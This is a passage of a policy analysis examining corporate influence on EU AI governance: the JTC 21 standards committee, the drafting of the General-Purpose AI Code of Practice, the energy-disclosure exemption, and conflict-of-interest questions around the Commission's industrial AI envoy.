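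A different safeguard is to make a summary traceable. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a system that attaches a verbatim quotation to every topic it finds in a submission, so an official who doubts a finding can check the original words. They applied it to 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, and it produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 supporting quotations. The system also found concerns outside the predefined categories, including age verification and censorship by payment processors.

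Quotations guard against invented views, but a summary that supports every claim with a genuine quotation could still leave out everyone who opposed the policy. Only a comparison with the full set of responses would reveal the omission.

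## Standards committees and the EU AI Act

Outsiders could test Canada's summary because the government had published the replies, but they cannot do the same for the standards that will give much of the EU AI Act its practical meaning. JTC 21, the committee that writes them, does not even publish a list of its members. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Companies will use the standards to find out what those words require, and will then assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems.

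### From request to legal presumption

In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the process for setting standards begins with a formal request listing the subjects they should cover. Before making a request, the Commission consults four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and amended it in 2025. It left out a third European standards body, ETSI. EU officials reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

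National standards bodies choose the experts for JTC 21. Each body runs a "mirror committee" of companies, academics and others, which follows JTC 21's work and decides the country's position. Membership usually costs money. A company can join the committee in every country where it has a branch, while a campaign group with one office can normally join only one.

The experts draft in five working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. Knowledge and time matter most at this stage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often starts with an open call for contributions, so a company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it as the first outline. A ready-made draft saves the other experts work, which is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff described in lobbying. An officer of one national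 AI committee said that about twenty people keep track of the drafts and at most five write them. Seven Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote.

Once a draft is ready, anyone may comment on it during a public enquiry. The comments go to a national body, which decides whether to pass them on. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that people seldom use this option for any kind of standard. Only the national bodies take part in the formal vote that follows, though the four funded organisations can appeal against a decision.

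The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act and its own request. For earlier laws it often hired consultants to do this, but for AI it relies on its own staff and its Joint Research Centre. In a February 2025 rehearsal, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard and write its own "common specifications" instead, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions.

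It is therefore much like the regulator in the advice model who lets a lab set the rule up to a limit. The limit protects the public only if officials notice when a text has crossed it, and they will probably spot a missing requirement more easily than a test that is slightly too lenient.

If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Elected politicians therefore have no formal say over a standard's content between passing the law and seeing the finished standard.

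### Two counts of one committee

Critics and the Commission disagree about who sits on JTC 21.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025, cited February 2026 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other sites for people described as taking part | Survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness |
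| People counted | 143 | Not published |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% (54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies) | Less than half, by implication |
| Other groups | Academia and think tanks 16%, civil society 9%, others 20% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together more than half |

A year earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission had agreed with the critics that industry was still the majority, and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. It did not explain in 2026 why its answer had changed. Some members may have joined or left in the meantime, but the two counts could also differ for other reasons.

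Corporate Europe Observatory identified only some of the members. If the committee had exactly 200 experts and all 78 people classed as company staff or consultants belonged to it, their share could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the 57 unidentified members were. Searching online may have found a larger share of the consultants, because they attract clients by advertising their expertise, although the group saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of members were more likely than others to announce their membership online. The questionnaire could be biased the other way, because people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The Commission gave no response rate.

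Both counts could be correct if they classified consultants differently. If the 24 consultants count as independents, company staff fall to 54 of the 143, or 38 per cent, and everyone else rises to 62 per cent. The campaigners' sample would then support the Commission's statement. The questionnaire's results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform, so the public cannot check whether it classified consultants this way.

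Outsiders cannot settle the matter from membership records either, because the platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and consultants need not publicly disclose their clients. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to make very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. If that happened as described, even an accurate headcount would not show how far members coordinate.

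The committee's confidentiality rules are a little narrower than the campaigners suggested. The campaigners quoted a code of conduct that commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence applies this to information left out of the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent. But the minutes are also confidential, so this makes little difference to the public.

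Some national bodies publish the membership of their AI mirror committees, and these lists are better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 30 industry members among the 52 on the Dutch committee, and found that industry also made up more than half of the French and British committees. Civil society accounted for only 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. (Britain still takes part in the European bodies.) Three countries are a small sample, but mirror committees decide how their countries vote, so over-representation there affects the decision more directly than a majority in the working groups.

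Employees of large companies sometimes lead the delegations as well. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three, according to the same investigation. Heads of delegation must present the nationally agreed position, not their employer's, though sources said a well-timed question or a half-hearted endorsement can influence the discussion. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that national bodies choose the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary.

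### What taking part costs

Galvagna interviewed JTC 21 experts and civil society representatives about what kept public-interest groups away. The sample was small, partly because the experts' names were hard to find. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), estimated that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month, with the most time needed when comments are being negotiated. Work on a standard in a new field such as AI lasts about five years. At ten hours each, an organisation following ten standards would need 100 hours a month, more than half a full-time job.

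Interviewees said that representatives had to attend nearly every meeting to be taken seriously, and that some consumer groups lost their standing in national committees because they had missed meetings. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress called the jargon "a real barrier". A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

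Eligibility rules keep out other groups. To join as a liaison organisation, a group needs member organisations or businesses in at least four countries, and fewer than a quarter of the relevant groups that Galvagna surveyed had them. To become one of the four funded organisations, a group needs mandates from two-thirds of EU member states, which no group at Galvagna's workshop had.

Lack of interest matters too. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer body among the four, asked a coalition of fifteen civil society groups working on AI policy how to reword the Act's vague terms. None replied, much as Olson's theory would predict.

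Union and consumer representatives who persist in standards work may see little of it in the final text. Saint-Aubin found the ETUC's suggestions for a 60-page standard reflected in only one footnote, and ANEC's six years of work on another standard changed one line. However, David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said that even industry experts are lucky if one to three lines of their contributions survive. Without a similar record of what companies proposed, the footnote does not show that unions fared worse than companies.

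Disputes with an identifiable winner are more informative. Giovannini said that ANEC had gathered evidence from burns hospitals that the usual surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe, but industry representatives on an international committee preferred to keep them. She thought safer materials would have cost more. Another committee, whose members came mainly from five lift manufacturers, chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission refused to cite the standard. Both accounts come from one side, and neither concerns AI. The lift case does show the Commission's review working, though on a requirement that officials could check by measurement.

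Civil society groups can still join by other means. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, joined JTC 21 in March 2026 through the British standards body. It has proposed definitions and tests for watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. In October it wrote that company representatives still overwhelmingly outnumbered others at meetings, because few public-interest organisations had the time or technical fluency to take part. This is one participant's impression, but it comes more than a year after the questionnaire in which non-industry members made up more than half. The impression and the questionnaire could both be accurate if many of those members seldom attend.

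The EU pays some of the cost. The figures below show each organisation's average annual grant for all its standards work, including AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
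| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

The total is about €4.2 million a year, of which almost two-fifths goes to SBS, an organisation for small businesses. Small firms' interests often differ from those of Microsoft or Google, since small firms may lack the staff to handle complicated paperwork. But they also build and sell AI systems, and may not share the interests of a person rejected by a hiring program. Counting all four organisations as a counterweight to industry is therefore debatable.

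The leadership posts may partly make up for the missing votes. A working group's leader judges when it has reached consensus, which can matter more than one vote at the end. The ETUC's task group produced a public newsletter, the questionnaire and proposals for wider participation, but it does not decide what the standards require. The Commission says that EU money offsets most of the organisations' costs, but accepts that they still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of skills. At €100,000 per specialist, the ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover everything from machinery to AI.

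### How far expertise justifies industry's role

The Commission defends industry's prominence on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. A standard that nobody can apply would not help providers or the people they affect.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on policy. The Commission answered that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

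This is a good argument against exclusion, but the campaigners mostly asked for disclosure. They wanted the public to know who employs each expert, which clients consultants represent, and what the minutes and working documents contain. Naming an expert's employer would not exclude anyone. The Commission said that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, that it would have to assess the effect on their business model, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. The commercial argument makes sense for drafts, because the two bodies' national members sell standards. It is much less persuasive for a list of employers, which is not for sale.

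Some of the hardest questions do not require engineering knowledge. James Davenport, a British expert on JTC 21, gave Galvagna the example of software that shortlists job applicants. If 80 men and 20 women apply and the program must choose ten, it could pick five of each, eight men and two women to match the applicants, or some other mix. Davenport said that neither EU nor British law specifies which, yet the program needs an answer. An engineer can make the software produce any of these results but has no special authority to say which is fair.

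Ansgar Koene, who represented Britain, said that working groups "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because members feel they have no right to define them. They write procedures instead, so a standard lists steps for a provider to take and document but sets no threshold. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes going further and legally forbidding the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values.

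If the standard sets no threshold, the provider chooses one, at least until a regulator or court intervenes. Shrishak pointed out that a company could then meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system. Industry can thus gain influence over a rule without outvoting anyone, and adding campaigners to the committee would not change that if all its members think parliament should set the threshold.

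### Quality management, the first finished standard

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as checking designs, approving changes and handling complaints. In December 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. European standards bodies often adopt international texts. Under agreements with ISO and IEC, they are supposed to give priority to international work that meets European needs, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's standards are adopted from IEC. Companies that sell worldwide also have a legitimate reason to want one set of procedures for every market.

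An expert active in both the European and the international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that a Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was JTC 21's editor for quality management.

The obstacle was that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns risk to the organisation, whereas the Act concerns risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hiring program might unfairly reject older applicants. If fixing it would cost the provider €2 million, and the provider expects only €500,000 in lawsuits and lost sales, a manager concerned with risk to the company could reasonably leave the fault alone. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts even if it never costs the company anything. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, added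 that the international standard deals with organisations and their processes, while the Act deals with products.

According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the JTC 21 expert Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act. The Commission later found "foundational differences" and ruled the standard unsuitable. Meanwhile, the committee had agreed to write its own text, reviewing the international standard line by line and keeping what fitted.

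The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected large companies of stalling to keep the subject at the international level. They offered no proof, and committees that need consensus are slow anyway. Delay also hurts companies, since they cannot use a presumption of conformity until the standards are in place. But it can bring them relief too. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes plans to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. It notes that missing standards and guidance had made the original date unrealistic for many businesses.

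JTC 21 completed a draft of the standard EN 18286 in October 2025. ANEC had contributed to it from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the final version in July 2026, and the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported that it was the first AI Act standard to be cited there. Since 14 October, providers who follow it have been presumed to meet Article 17, the Act's quality management requirement. They still have to show separately that their systems are accurate enough and that people can oversee them.

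If the anonymous expert described the dispute correctly, some of the best-resourced participants lost the main argument, most likely because the Commission would not have cited the text they wanted and the rest of the committee therefore had little to gain by agreeing to it. Anyone judging by headcounts alone would have predicted a different result. But the Commission had a clear legal definition to apply here, and few choices in a technical standard are so easy to check against the Act.

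Industry's influence on the details of EN 18286 is also much harder to trace. Readers of the October 2025 draft can see what changed afterwards, but not who wrote each clause before then. Many other drafts also have international origins. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO or IEC texts. It could identify the editors of seven such texts, and six of those editors worked for companies. The funded European organisations have no automatic right to join the international committees, so a clause written there may reach JTC 21 before they have a chance to comment.

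### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not making the process open and accountable. It cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, partly because the Commission initiates and closely monitors them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that an overriding public interest justified access to harmonised standards that had legal effects.

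The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to read the law does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. In August 2025 it had also told the campaigners that its digital department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. However, five officials in that department can open JTC 21's folders on the CEN-CENELEC platform. The Commission's answer may be legally correct, since reading a file on someone else's platform is not obviously the same as holding it. But it leaves officials able to consult records that citizens cannot obtain from them. Corporate Europe Observatory did not test this position by asking the Commission to review its refusal.

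Anjinho was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify access to documents about the process. She asked the Commission what legal means it had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

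On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the official summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

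The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not breached its administrative duties, but she did not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Doing so would have required affiliation data that nobody has published. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her remit because they are private organisations.

### The proposed new regulation

A better opportunity to change the rules had come seven weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, when the Commission proposed a law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. That regulation governs European standard-setting and provides the funding for the four organisations. The Brussels Times reported that the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add transparency and accountability requirements. It would also guarantee free access to standards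 developed under EU law. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four.

Developing standards faster could help or hurt groups with few staff. If a standard takes ten hours a month regardless of the timetable, finishing two years sooner would save a union representative 240 hours. If the committee fits the same work into the shorter period, the monthly load rises by half to fifteen hours, which is too much for someone who could barely spare ten.

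The proposal would also let the Commission send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). This could bring in specialists the present system misses, such as the open-source developers Adach expects to benefit (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). But a company with a large standards department can follow work in another organisation far more easily than ANEC can.

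National bodies would have to reduce the cost of participation for small firms. The small-business association SMEunited nonetheless warned, in a press release carried as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the plan could narrow small firms' role to standards that support EU legislation. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SMEunited and a builders' federation then joined SBS in calling for stronger representation.

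Voting rights may be the most important omission from the proposed regulation. In December 2025 the German occupational safety body KAN (2025) welcomed several measures that the Commission was then considering, including stronger voting rights for groups that represent society and a guaranteed minimum level of participation. The Brussels Times and Eunews reported in October that the proposal would widen participation, but mentioned no new voting rights. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the regulation and could add these rights.

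## Codes and advice drafted in invited groups

Experts reach JTC 21 through a national standards body, but for some other texts a public body chooses the people itself. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In June 2026 it made Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, its envoy for industrial AI. Both times, critics objected that companies had gained a privileged position.

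### How the Code's authors worked

Companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, such as documenting how they trained a model. No harmonised standard yet explains how to meet these duties, so for now the Code does. A company that does not sign it must convince the AI Office by other means that it complies.

Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite all such companies to help draw up a code, and says that civil society groups, academics and others may support the process. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl in April 2025. The organisations joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks,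 technical safeguards, and company governance. Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models.

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, wrote each draft and gathered comments before writing the next. Participants had no vote and could change the text only by persuading the chairs, so time with the chairs was valuable.

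Most participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes fell before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion. Campaigners and small firms outnumbered the model providers, so voting on questions might have helped them, but they struggled to coordinate because they had no full list of participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

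Model providers could attend these meetings too, but the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invited companies included fifteen from the United States, nearly half the total. There were therefore probably a little over thirty, less than a tenth of the number of approved organisations. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but they are little evidence of who had the chairs' attention.

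### The complaint about privileged access

In its published description of the process, the Commission justified the separate workshops by saying that providers were the Code's main addressees and would inform each round of drafting. This makes sense as far as it goes, since the Code tells a few dozen companies how to test and document their models, and the chairs needed to know whether those companies could meet a draft's requirements. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise, since the Office had also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

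Needing the companies' knowledge does not explain why other participants could not learn what the companies said. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them. Confidentiality is a poor excuse, because the companies were already speaking in front of their competitors. In Krishna and Morgan's account of rival experts, an opponent is most useful when she can answer a specific claim. If a company told the chairs that a test would take six months, an independent evaluator who knew it took three weeks would have had no chance to object.

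Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told the groups at that point that only minor changes were possible. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council's members are in dispute with AI companies over copyright, but its complaints about short deadlines match those of groups with other interests.

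Access seems to have narrowed further. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in late June that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Other participants had already sent their last comments at the end of March.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, a French consultancy, shared the contract with Intellera, an Italian consultancy owned by Accenture, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges each corporate member between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

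Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Whether the ties mattered depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said they organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Summarising hundreds of comments for thirteen busy people could give a consultant a great deal of influence over the text, whereas booking rooms gives none. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium had carried out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

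### Two provisions from draft to draft

The drafts were public, so anyone can see what changed. Two of the most contested provisions concerned discrimination by AI systems and the copyright status of training data that a company gets from someone else.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Training data from third parties |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | Company must carry out copyright "due diligence" |
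| Second draft, December 2024 | On the list of risks that companies must assess | Still "due diligence" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional, unless reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that companies must always assess | No separate measure |

Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft argued in confidential papers, using identical wording, that discrimination belonged among the optional risks. The third draft listed it there, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies "got their way".

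The order of events fits that conclusion, but there are other explanations. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or copied from a common source such as a trade association, but not that the chairs followed them. The papers that the campaigners saw had gone to member state governments. The chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. Someone who wanted to keep discrimination on the list could reply that the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about this, and lobbying might decide the outcome in such cases.

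Pressure also came from outside the working groups. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. To separate these influences, a researcher would need the written comments on the second draft, the minutes of the provider workshops and the chairs' reasons for each change. If academics and campaigners had also questioned whether discrimination fitted the legal definition, the case for company influence would be much weaker.

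The campaigners' investigation also appeared before the final text. The third draft had called only for reasonable efforts by companies to reduce the risk of output that infringes copyright. The final version calls for "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards, which is arguably firmer. Risks to fundamental rights also remain among the kinds a company must consider when it looks for systemic risks beyond the four it must always assess. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

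External evaluation fared better than either provision in the table. Companies resisted it, but a non-profit representative who followed the talks told the campaigners that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The final Code requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies therefore lost more on the subject they fought less hard. This is consistent with effective lobbying, but also with the chairs caring more about some subjects than others. Bengio, one of the chairs, had been warning publicly about loss of control over advanced AI since 2023.

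This provision now matters beyond the companies that signed the Code. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told journalists that the Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's articles require model evaluations but do not say outsiders must carry them out, and one of its recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing". Her description is closer to the Code than to the Act. The AI Office has asked the largest companies how they use outside experts, so the drafters' voluntary text is shaping what officials expect under the law.

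### The threat not to sign

Model providers could also influence the Code by refusing to sign it. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get the companies to sign.

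Such threats are hard to assess because only the company knows what it would accept. Suppose a company would have to spend €10 million to prove its compliance without the Code. It should sign any Code that costs it less than that. But if it says it will refuse to sign if the Code costs more than €6 million, and the chairs believe it, they may weaken the text to meet that limit, saving the company up to €4 million.

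Google did sign, as did Amazon and Microsoft, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Google's doubts may have been a bluff, or the later drafts may have satisfied it. The Commission also had some leverage, because it warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information.

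Campaign groups could leave too, but their departure did the Commission much less harm. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence would let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result.

### The gap on energy data

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, then found a clause that seemed to demand less than the law. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date records of a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they do not know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing resources they used. The Code's documentation form also lets a company state what information it lacks if it cannot make an estimate because its hardware or cloud supplier has withheld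 critical information.

It is hard to see when a company would need this exemption. A 90-day training run on 100,000 chips, each rated at 700 watts, would use about 151 gigawatt-hours at full power (100,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 2,160 hours). A company would need its supplier's help to account accurately for cooling and other equipment, but it presumably knows how many chips it rented and for how long.

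Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025). The Commission had told him that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho then asked the Commission why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give it general validity across the EU. The inquiry began on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

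If the Commission's view is right, the drafters had more power over details than their formal role suggests. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, and the companies' duties began on 2 August. Rejecting the whole Code over one line in a form would have left companies without guidance on that day. Officials who can only accept or reject a text under such a deadline will probably accept one that is good enough overall, even if it contains clauses they would have rejected individually. This does not show that a company asked for the exemption. The chairs may have believed a plausible story about uncooperative suppliers.

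European Ombudswoman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result. Her encouragement does not bind the Commission.

### The envoy for industrial AI

A single adviser can matter as much as a working group, and the advice he gives in meetings is not open to comment. Jim Hagemann Snabe is an unpaid special adviser to the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, until the end of March 2027. He is to write a report on AI infrastructure, advanced AI and the use of AI in industry. In *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission said it chose him for expertise "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission" and had checked for conflicts of interest beforehand.

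On 10 June 2026 a group of campaign organisations asked von der Leyen to revoke the appointment of Siemens chair Snabe as AI envoy. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cited a rule that commissioners must ensure that an adviser's duties do not conflict with his outside activities. Siemens sells factory automation and industrial software, so it stands to gain from policies that speed up industrial AI. It was also among the main supporters of taking products covered by the EU's machinery rules out of the AI Act, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, citing Politico. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, quoted in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, alleged that Snabe also owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI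 companies.

A few days before the letter, the Commission had said that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). The Commission did not regard his position at Siemens as a conflict. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) quotes spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said that the Commission stood fully behind the AI Act and that Snabe was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

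These safeguards seem to be aimed at the wrong companies. Of the firms Snabe was connected with, Siemens perhaps has the most direct interest in industrial AI, and he still chairs its board. Suspending a board seat also does not affect the value of any shares. The Commission cannot easily separate innovation from regulation here, because whether the AI Act covers machinery affects how cheaply a factory can adopt AI.

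The Commission also points out that Snabe's report will be public, so others can criticise it. That is a reasonable answer for the report, but he also gives advice in other ways. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September he told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models. Many people with no stake in Siemens would agree with him, but an industrial company that sells and uses AI would also want commissioners to hear this advice, and outsiders cannot examine the reasoning he gave them.

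The Ombudsman has opened two inquiries. In the first, announced in September, she asked the Commission to answer the campaigners' June letter, which it had ignored, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). She opened the second on 12 November, after four civil society organisations complained. According to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), Anjinho will examine whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict of interest. She can inspect documents that the Commission refused to give MEPs and journalists. But her inquiry concerns the Commission's checks, so even a critical finding would not establish that Snabe had given biased advice.

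### Undisclosed ties and the shortage of experts

Readers of Snabe's report will know that he chairs Siemens, but *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, did not name the companies that five of its seventeen authors had ties to. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl, all of which AI rules might affect. The article argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence, a position that would suit a company hoping to avoid regulation.

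It would be unfair to treat the article as lobbying. All five are prominent researchers whose company roles anyone could look up, and the other twelve authors presumably agreed with the argument. The article also called for evaluation and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either. Still, an official who sees university affiliations on a paper has little reason to look for company roles.

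Disclosing conflicts of interest may help less than one would hope. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high, and they exaggerated more when they had to reveal this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration.

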